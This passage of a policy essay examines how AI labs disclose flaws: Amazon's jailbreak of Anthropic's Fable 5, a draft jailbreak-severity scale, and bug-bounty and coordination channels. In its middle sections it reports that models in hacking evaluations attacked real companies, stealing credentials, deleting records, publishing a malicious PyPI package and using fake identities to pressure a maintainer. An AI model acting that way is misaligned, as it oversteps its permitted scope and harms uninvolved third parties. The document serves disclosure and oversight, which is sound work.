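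Amazon helped with the repair. Just before the relaunch, its cloud business, AWS, published *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a post by its security chief, Amy Herzog. Herzog writes that Amazon's testers had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable 5's protections, and that the model no longer gives adversaries "significant new security capabilities". She says a company releasing a model should also consider the model's effects on the internet and society. The post doesn't mention the jailbreak report or Jassy's conversations with officials, so it doesn't explain why Amazon went to the government.

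By September the two companies had built a set of safeguards together, which AWS (2026) advertised with the next version, Fable 5.1. It is good when the finder of a flaw helps fix it, but because Amazon helped, it can no longer judge independently whether the fix works.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had argued about whether the jailbreak was serious without agreeing on what "serious" meant. On 30 June Anthropic announced that it was drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is with Amazon, which had found the flaw, and with Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

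The draft that Anthropic published soon afterwards is called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist, including other AI models. The top score, 4, is for output that would significantly speed up even an expert, with severe consequences.
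2. Breadth is how many different targets and kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
3. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that a trusted finder keeps secret gets 0.

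If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. The assessor can raise this level but not lower it, for example because the model revealed a critical vulnerability in widely used software, no fix is likely soon, or attackers could combine the jailbreak with another. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that turns off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and one that produces a textbook example of SQL injection is CJS-0.

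Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model then and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had a way into a huge number of systems that nobody knew how to defend. An assessor could also have raised the final level because the software was so widely used. If the same jailbreak got the same answer from the same model today, the capability gain would be 0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. Scoring would stop there, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

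A score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. Measuring severity this way makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but when one developer releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of everybody else's models get lower severity scores even though nobody has fixed them.

The next table applies the axes to Amazon's finding. These are not official ratings, only what each side's description would imply.

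| Axis | As Anthropic described it | As the administration described it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, since weaker models did the same | High, since it opened the full abilities of Mythos |
| Breadth | Low, since it unblocked one borderline behaviour | High, if "full" is accurate |
| Ease of weaponisation | High, since the technique was simple | No public description |
| Discoverability | High, since it resembled an everyday request | No public description |

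By Anthropic's description, the finding rates CJS-0 and the last three rows don't count. By the administration's description, it would probably rate high or critical. The scale doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that the rating depends almost entirely on capability gain, which the two sides could have measured together.

The table also shows a weakness in the draft. Anthropic cited the technique's simplicity to officials as evidence that it was harmless, but simplicity raises the score on the third and fourth axes. If an assessor decided that the technique gave attackers even a slight advantage, those high scores would count, and the finding could rise by more than one level. Moussouris's description of a manual process with several steps would lower the third score somewhat. A finder and a developer are likely to disagree about whether attackers gain a slight advantage or none, and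 the draft doesn't specify who decides.

Discoverability also depends on how people handle the report. The technique would have scored low on discoverability while only Amazon and Anthropic knew about it. The government's reaction made the jailbreak easier to find, whatever its original severity, because newspapers and blogs publicly explained the technique within days of the order.

The security newsletter *Resilient Cyber* also criticises the draft CJS scale in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. Anthropic modelled the scale on CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities, and both give little indication of how much harm a flaw would do in a particular organisation. The same jailbreak is far more serious in an AI agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. That's a fair point, but a finder often can't know where a model is in use. It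 makes more sense for the finder and developer to score the jailbreak itself, and for each deployer to adjust the score to its own systems.

The newsletter also objects that the scale belongs to the companies whose models it will rate. It would prefer an independent owner such as OWASP, a nonprofit already developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author helped found that project and so isn't neutral, but the objection is sound. Anthropic measured its own model's jailbreak against weaker models it chose itself, and no scale can make that comparison independent. In late November 2026 Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft.

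### When a rival should go to the government

In ordinary software disclosure, a government usually receives a report so that it can warn people or protect its own systems. Jassy spoke to officials of a government that could also force the product off the market. A finder who reports a flaw to such officials warns them and, intentionally or not, invites them to punish the developer.

A lab should go to the government immediately if attackers are already using a jailbreak, or if it enables something so dangerous that public agencies must protect themselves before a fix exists. Otherwise the lab should give the developer a few days first, as it would before warning deployers, and go to the government if the developer doesn't respond. No public evidence suggests that attackers were using Amazon's technique, and Anthropic had had at most two days to respond. Based on what is publicly known, Amazon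 should have waited a little longer.

Amazon can reasonably reply that Fable 5 was an unusual product. Anthropic itself had warned of what Mythos could do without safeguards, and the government had taken charge of preparing for it. Jassy was also already talking to White House officials about other matters, and he could hardly have denied knowing of a problem if they had asked. But a company that decides to speak early should choose carefully whom to tell. CAISI's researchers knew how to test a model's safeguards, while a Treasury secretary who hears about a jailbreak by telephone has to rely on someone else's summary of what it means.

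Any such conversation should come with a written report, or one should follow within hours. The report should include the details the developer needs to check the finding and the results of the same test on weaker models, including some from other companies, because a jailbreak that gives people nothing they couldn't get from existing tools is rarely an emergency. Amazon's researchers had tried Opus as well as Fable 5, so they had at least part of this comparison. The report should state the limits of the finding just as clearly. "We found no new vulnerabilities in real software" would have been a very useful sentence for Bessent to read. The finder should also disclose any financial stake, such as an investment in the developer or a competing product.

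The developer should normally receive the same report at the same time. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence, so it had to guess which report worried the officials. By that evening it had checked the report it suspected and found that GPT-5.5 could match the results. With one day of testing with the NSA or CAISI, Anthropic could have shown officials that claim before they decided, and government experts could have checked it. The government might still have imposed the controls, but both sides would have been arguing about the same evidence.

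A finder sometimes has good reason not to tell the developer about a flaw. If it suspects that the developer is hiding a breach or breaking the law, a warning might let the developer destroy evidence. The government may also need to protect its sources, as it may have needed to with its suspicions about Chinese access to Mythos. But those suspicions were separate from Amazon's jailbreak, and officials could have kept them secret while telling the developer everything about the jailbreak.

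Anthropic has since promised to notify the government itself about significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for independent testing, and give officials early access to its most powerful models. It has also opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks and will join a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans a shared industry playbook for responding to jailbreaks. These promises suggest a better order for the next finder to follow. The finder could first report the jailbreak to the developer and ask it to confirm by a certain date that it has told the government. The developer could include its own tests when it does so. If the developer decided the jailbreak wasn't significant enough to pass on, the finder could still go to the government directly and explain the disagreement.

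The government's response will affect whether companies report flaws at all. Amazon's report was about Anthropic, but on 3 July OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was still on hold while OpenAI discussed its release with officials, according to Axios. A lab that warns the government about a competitor may therefore delay its own products too. That could discourage malicious complaints, but it also gives labs acting in good faith a reason to keep quiet about dangerous flaws.

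Officials could reduce this fear by publishing in advance how they will handle reports. The severity scale isn't enough, because it rates the danger of a jailbreak but not the harm of a recall. Withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also took them away from people using them to repair software, including Glasswing's members. A government should order a recall only if it has reproduced the jailbreak, compared the result with what other available models can do, and concluded that a narrower measure, such as blocking the affected kind of request, wouldn't be enough.

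## One testing firm, four AI companies, four separate announcements

Amazon's jailbreak concerned one developer, but in July 2026 Anthropic found a problem that also affected OpenAI, Meta and Google, because all four companies used the same firm, Irregular, to test how well their models could hack. Irregular had mistakenly left some of its tests connected to the internet, and the models had broken into the systems of real companies. Irregular says it told every affected developer in late July, but the developers told the public one at a time, over seven weeks.

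### What went wrong in the tests

The tests were a hacking exercise called capture the flag, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Developers use these exercises to learn how dangerous a model could be, so they turn off the filters that normally block hacking. Irregular, a three-year-old Israeli start-up, created the fictional companies and the computers the models were supposed to attack.

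According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Claude could reach the internet. In one exercise, Irregular had given the fictional company a name that matched a real web domain. When Claude had trouble reaching the fictional company, it found the real one online and attacked that instead. OpenAI, Meta and Google later described the same coincidence of names.

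The most serious harm made public came from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from the company with the unlucky name and got into a database of live customer or business records. Anthropic later reported in a reassessment that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July account had not mentioned. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Mythos 5 then used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems. An unnamed research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

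OpenAI (2026) reported that its model had exploited one real website and used login details it found there. Meta's model broke into one company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini got into three. It guessed passwords in one case and found exposed credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google says Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real, and did no damage.

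### From the first intrusion to the last announcement

Nobody noticed these intrusions for months. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a separate incident that didn't involve Irregular. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found its first three incidents within two days.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems, which Anthropic doesn't discover until August or later |
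| April | The earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's first report |
| May | Gemini gets into three companies' systems |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies its three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations, but can't reach one of them |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes |
| About 5 August | Meta confirms its incident |
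| Mid-August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents after a *Wall Street Journal* report |

Each company had a reason for its timing. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly. Meta said it had learned of the problem from Irregular and would publish a full review once it had all the facts, according to 凤凰网's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's reporting. The same report cites an AI executive who said developers had no legal duty to disclose such results but might do so to get ahead of lawmakers and regulators. Google heard about the incidents at the end of July and felt they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

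Irregular's reason is harder to accept. The firm says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it held back its account until "all relevant customers" had commented, out of respect for their own processes. But Google had not commented by then. About a week earlier, Irregular had declined to tell a reporter whether any other clients were affected, as Martin (2026) describes in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Readers of the August account therefore had good reason to think the list was complete. Irregular may have owed its clients confidentiality, but it could have said that four were affected and one had not yet spoken, without naming Google.

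### When the owners of the hacked systems heard

The two organisations that Anthropic reached on 27 July had not noticed the intrusions. The earliest of the three incidents had happened about three months earlier. Anthropic says it has since notified everyone affected, but anyone whose system Claude entered in January must have waited at least six months to be told.

The other companies gave much less detail. OpenAI said on 4 August that the affected third parties knew, but did not say when they had found out. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, as saying "We ensured the three entities were made aware", also without a date. Google learned of the May intrusions only in late July, so the three entities probably waited about two months or longer to be told. Meta seems not to have said publicly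 when the company whose systems its model entered was told.

These owners needed to know first. The models had got in through weak passwords, exposed credentials and other basic faults that a criminal could also have used. An owner who knows about the intrusion can change the passwords, check whether anyone else got in the same way, and warn customers whose data was exposed, all without knowing which model was responsible or why. Even Anthropic, which appears to have acted faster than the others, identified its incidents on a Friday and wrote to the owners the following Monday. It could have sent a short warning that Friday and the details later.

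### What four announcements cost

Separate announcements made it hard for the public to see that the incidents had a common cause. OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), an automated summary dated 5 August, credited the UK's AI institute with revealing the incidents at Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, but the institute had reported a different incident the day before. Five days later, OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) traced all three companies' incidents to one badly configured test environment at Irregular.

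In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) explains that people will worry about what AI can do if four labs independently lose control of four models, but should ask how labs choose and check their suppliers if one supplier makes a mistake. A government that mistook a supplier's error for four separate losses of control might restrict the models and leave the testing firms alone.

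Anthropic spoke first, and for five days the coverage was about it alone. Good Morning America reported that Anthropic's models had "escaped", although Anthropic had said that Claude never deliberately tried to escape and had simply found an open connection. When Irregular published its account, the only incident it examined was one of Anthropic's. Some of this attention was natural, since Anthropic had reported more incidents than OpenAI or Meta, and in more detail. But such attention also gives the next company a reason to report less. Going last had a disadvantage too. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) said that Google had kept the matter quiet "for months", although Google had known for about seven weeks.

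The models were also at fault, so the incidents can't be explained by a single mistake at Irregular. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026), though, said in August that the story "was never about the models". In July, Anthropic had similarly described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It later withdrew that judgement, concluding that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the PyPI incident and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

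Models also behaved differently after the same kind of mistake. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. Google says it doesn't regard Gemini's behaviour as misalignment. That may be correct, since Gemini stopped by itself, but Anthropic's first explanation also sounded reasonable. Anthropic has now given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records for an independent investigation. Google's conclusion would be more convincing if an outsider had checked it.

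The parties haven't agreed on basic facts either. Irregular says the problem came from "a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, and a source told Axios that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on how the tests should run. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, instead described a configuration mistake in November, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Both a misunderstanding and a configuration mistake could have contributed, but the cause affects what each company needs to change.

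Irregular's account didn't settle these questions. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular gave no total number of incidents, only words such as "several" and "a handful". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disputed the claim that the cases were not materially separate. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he said. He was right, because each hacked company had its own losses and its own repairs to make.

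### The UK institute's test

UK AISI also had a testing accident in July, and gave a much better account of it. From 25 to 28 July it ran two hacking challenges a total of 122 times, according to its technical report, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). This time the internet access was deliberate, so that models could download tools as a real attacker would. The instructions specified which networks were in bounds, but not how the models could use the rest of the internet.

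In 10 of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. That model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code and that the institute found no resulting harm.

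UK AISI acted much faster than Irregular because it was monitoring its own tests. It noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. By 4 August, ten days after the test began, it had published its report and worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the models had left behind and notify the users the models had contacted. Irregular's tests had been reaching outside systems since at least January, and it apparently learned of this in July from a customer.

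The institute was slower to tell the developers. OpenAI says it heard on 3 August, six days after the institute detected the activity and one day before publication. An earlier warning would have been useful because the two labs' models had affected each other. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left exposed. The lab responsible for the token needed to cancel it, and neither lab could have fully understood the episode from its own model's records.

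The institute's report was also more complete. It named the models, counted their actions, gave the detection times and promised an independent review. The institute then searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. OpenAI's post, published the same day as the report, also counted 19 actions and attributed two of them to its own model. Agreement was easier to reach than it would have been at Irregular, because one public body had run the whole test, held all the records and had no commercial clients to protect.

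According to OpenAI, the institute also acknowledged that its lack of instructions about using the internet may have contributed to the incident. Anthropic left this incident out of its reassessment of the Irregular tests and planned a separate assessment of the transcripts. That was sensible, because an explanation of one incident might not fit the other. In Irregular's test, Anthropic had told Mythos 5 in the prompt that it was offline, whereas the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

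### Telling several rivals at once

In July, Anthropic mostly notified people in the right order. It told the owners and the supplier before the public, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI. But Anthropic published the day after that, when OpenAI had barely had time to check its own records. OpenAI was ready by 4 August, and Meta at about the same time. If Anthropic had waited five or six days, three of the four companies could have announced the problem together. The delay would have done little harm, provided everyone warned the owners immediately.

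Anthropic could reply that early publication helps companies the finder doesn't know about. It found its own incidents only because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI couldn't have known that its disclosure would lead Anthropic to Irregular. That is a good reason to publish quickly when nobody knows who else is affected, but a weaker one once the finder has traced the problem to a supplier, because the supplier has a list of its customers.

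A lab in Anthropic's position should therefore ask the supplier to send the same notice to every affected developer on the same day, and to confirm how many it has told. If the supplier refuses, the lab can write to its competitors itself and tell them which tests to check. A clearinghouse could also send the notices, and would arouse less suspicion among the companies. When the problem is a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, there is no supplier to ask, so the finder has to send the notices itself. Sending them all at the same time keeps any company from getting a head start on the repair or the publicity.

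The notice should also set a publication date that doesn't depend on everyone's consent. If the others had waited for Google, the public would have heard nothing until 18 September, and perhaps not even then without the *Wall Street Journal*. A company that isn't ready can say it is still investigating. The finder shouldn't disclose a competitor's incident based on a guess, but the supplier can publish the number of affected customers so that readers know if any haven't come forward.

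On that date, the companies and the supplier should publish one account of the facts. It should cover when the tests ran, how the models reached the internet, how many outside systems they entered, what they took or changed, and when the systems' owners found out. Each developer can add its own explanation of its model's behavior, and where the parties disagree, the account can include both versions. The explanations can come later, since Anthropic's first one was wrong partly because the company rushed. Anthropic also missed the January incident at first, so the account needs dated corrections.

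Whoever first identifies a hacked system should contact its owner that day, even if the companies haven't settled who was at fault. They should tell the owner when the intrusion happened, how the model got in and which credentials to change. The public account can leave out the owners' names unless they agree to be named. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold most of its transcripts in July, since they could have exposed organisations that had never agreed to take part in a test.

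## Where a report can be sent, and what stands in the way

A lab that finds a jailbreak in several rivals' models has to find the right channel at each company, without a list of affected companies like the one Irregular had for its mistake. Most large developers exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary bug bounties, and the two that pay for them require secrecy. Several groups want a shared channel that would reach every developer at once, but so far only parts of one exist.

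### What each developer accepts

These are the main routes for reporting a jailbreak, according to the companies' own terms and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 survey:

| Developer and subject | Route | Who can use it | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Bounty of up to $35,000 | Accepted applicants | Contract, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | Unpaid programme | Anyone | Finder agrees the timing of publication |
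| Anthropic, other subjects | Email | Anyone | No contract |
| OpenAI, biology | Bounty of up to $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Contract |
| OpenAI, other subjects | Content-report form, occasional private bounties | Anyone for the form | Contract for the biology bounties, varies otherwise |
| Google | Feedback buttons in the product | Any user | No contract |
| Meta | None in its bounty | – | – |
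| xAI | Email | Anyone | No contract |

The two biology bounties pay for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward in July, when it turned a temporary programme for GPT-5.5 into a permanent one. Both companies choose who takes part and make participants sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants may tell others that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, including one it has already fixed, but Anthropic may share or publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) similarly puts all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under its NDA.

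These terms are especially awkward for a competitor's staff. If a Google researcher joined Anthropic's programme and found a jailbreak that also worked on Gemini, the NDA, read literally, would stop the researcher from telling Google. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position on such jailbreaks ambiguous. Anthropic could itself warn Google, but the published terms don't require it to.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a working prompt could help somebody make a biological weapon. But once the developer has blocked the jailbreak, there is little reason to stop the finder from saying that it existed and how long the fix took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected labs. They would also let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

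Anthropic already runs a programme much like this for one kind of flaw. Shortly after Fable 5 returned to the market, it invited researchers to submit jailbreaks that get the model to help with hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit one without an NDA, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. They think Anthropic is more open about hacking than about biology because the government had just forced Fable 5 offline, not because the risk is smaller. That is probably part of the reason, but software security also has a long tradition of publication, and people can patch the software that a leaked hacking jailbreak would help attack.

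The finder has to report other jailbreaks of Claude by email. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives one address, and the May 2026 rules of its public bounty give another. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty accepts prompt injections and some harmful actions by AI agents, but not jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). In the 2024 rules of its security bounty, OpenAI said that model safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It now offers $50,000 for a single jailbreak, so it evidently finds some individual reports useful.

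### Feedback buttons and unanswered email

Google's bounty for AI flaws excludes jailbreaks and alignment problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google asking people to report these through "in-product feedback" instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe or harmful, but gets no acknowledgement and has nowhere to explain how the jailbreak works. A separate form for unlawful content has a warning that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action.

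A thumbs-down button is a sensible way to collect thousands of complaints about individual answers, but it is useless for reporting a finding such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's secret interference with an experiment, which took 20 runs and their transcripts to establish. Google says in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that its engineers sometimes can't reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear video. That is a good reason to ask finders for more detail, which the buttons don't do.

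Meta's bug bounty covers only privacy and security problems, such as the extraction of training data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). A lab could therefore use it to report a data leak but not a jailbreak. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Of the three, only Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreak reports, so the grade is a poor guide to where a report will get attention.

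xAI's bounty also excludes jailbreaks, but xAI gives an email address for them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. xAI's *Trust & Safety* page says "We take every report seriously." The company may have read the report and acted on it, but a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether to wait, write again or warn somebody else.

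Many smaller companies have no channel for reports. Piao, Li and Woods, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established way to report a vulnerability. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), found that vendors focus on technical flaws, although most of the incidents it examined involved unsafe content.

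A large lab can often avoid these channels because its staff know people at the rival company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that finders often need such contacts to get attention. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, says that even then labs dispute the severity of its findings and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. A private message to a friend may leave no official record, which matters if the companies later disagree about who knew what, so a lab should also send the report to the company's official address.

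### How CERT/CC handled two jailbreaks

CERT/CC accepts reports about any company's products. In March 2025 it began notifying developers of two jailbreaks that David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle had reported, one each. Both jailbreaks worked on chatbots from many companies with almost identical wording. One affected eight services, and the other affected seven of those eight.

CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), also known by its number, VU#667211, came out on 25 April. It records when CERT/CC notified each developer and what the developer replied:

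| Developer | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Reply recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | "Not affected", with a statement |
| Google | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X, for Grok | 8 April | 17 | None |

In a reply dated 27 March, DeepSeek thanked CERT/CC for the report but said the model had made up the system prompt and internal parameters it appeared to reveal in the reported example. DeepSeek therefore considered the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections.

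DeepSeek was right to distinguish a real leak from an invented one, since a leak would have needed a different fix. But its objection doesn't support the label "not affected". A traditional jailbreak was what CERT/CC had reported, and DeepSeek didn't deny that it worked. The label comes from ordinary software, where a company can check whether its product contains the faulty code. For a model, it would be more useful to record whether the developer reproduced the behaviour, whether it considers it a flaw, and whether it has changed anything.

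CERT/CC published the claim that DeepSeek's chatbot was affected by the jailbreak even though DeepSeek disagreed, and it included the company's reason. If a competitor had found the jailbreak, this record would have been much better than two rival press releases, because an outside body had sent the reports and dated the replies.

The record also has gaps. According to the record, "various affected vendors" had made statements and changed their services, but six of the seven entries contain no statement, so a customer can't tell which vendors fixed what. Microsoft's Copilot is listed among the affected services, but Microsoft has no entry. X was notified 33 days after the first group, which left it only 17 days before publication. The record doesn't include a reason for the delay. As coordinator, CERT/CC could show publicly which vendors hadn't answered, but it couldn't make them answer.

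### What labs share with each other

Developers can also warn each other directly under the information-sharing agreement of the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded. The agreement could partly make up for the secrecy of the biology bounties, because Anthropic can tell OpenAI about a jailbreak of Claude, which a bounty participant may be unable to do.

Nobody outside the Forum seems to know how often members share reports under the agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask members to use it heavily and publish how much they use it. The Irregular case isn't encouraging, because the published accounts describe Irregular notifying OpenAI but don't mention the Forum, even though Anthropic and OpenAI are both members. The Forum could publish the number of reports shared each quarter and the typical time before members received them, without revealing any jailbreak.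 Even if members used the agreement heavily, reports wouldn't automatically reach companies outside the Forum.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight.

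*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned body that would set standards for reporting safety incidents, testing models before release and certifying outside auditors. The companies modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokers. FINRA can fine its members and answers to a federal agency, but the new body's enforcement powers were still undecided in September. Its incident rules would cover developers' reports about themselves. The published plans don't specify whether it would also accept a report from one lab about another.

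李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's story, says the AI safety organization that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up probably wouldn't include Meta or many developers of open models in its first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry fear the organization could become a barrier to competitors. If it handles flaw reports, companies outside it will need the same warnings as its founders.

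### Whether antitrust law prevents sharing

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver to coordinate on safety, according to Claims Journal. He is probably right about flaw reports, because telling a rival how its safeguards fail helps it compete. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission also said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

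The legal risk increases if the companies start agreeing on what to do about a flaw. One lab can tell a rival that the rival's model deceives users. But if both then agreed to delay their next models or hide the flaw from customers, they would be making a joint business decision that could leave customers worse off. A flaw report therefore shouldn't include prices, sales or release plans that the developer doesn't need for the fix.

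Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. It would cover a jailbreak that helps with bioweapons, but might not cover a leak of users' phone numbers. The proposal was part of the annual defence bill by mid-September, but according to Claims Journal, Congress was unlikely to pass any AI legislation before the end of the year. Labs can send each other ordinary reports without waiting for the exemption, though it might reassure cautious lawyers.

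### One form for every developer

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven questions on OpenAI's security form to 53 on the one from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. Most forms asked for the model's name but not its exact version or whether the finder had used the app or the API, details engineers need to reproduce a flaw. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had published the flaw or planned to.

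A jailbreak that works on a dozen companies' models could take a day or more to report, by the estimate of Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They built FLARE-AI so that a finder could write one report and send it to everyone affected. It works as follows:

1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves sexual images of children.
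2. The form then shows only relevant questions. Six answers are compulsory, and a finder who wants to give more detail can fill in up to 30.
3. The system produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models named in it.
4. The finder downloads the report and chooses who receives it. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy by default.

The design suits a lab reporting on several rivals, because everyone gets the same text and the lab can't easily give a favoured partner a better version. A lab usually shouldn't use the option to report anonymously, because the developer would have nobody to question and wouldn't know that the finder was a competitor.

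FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it came out in July 2026. Longpre and colleagues describe automatic delivery to dozens of possible recipients, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that only a few organisations were receiving reports. Security researchers tested prototypes on real flaws they had found, which helped improve the form, but nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed faster.

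One place FLARE-AI sends reports is CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* says that CERT/CC specialists review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also publish an advisory or assign a CVE number. This makes FLARE-AI more useful than a mailing list, because someone is responsible for following up.

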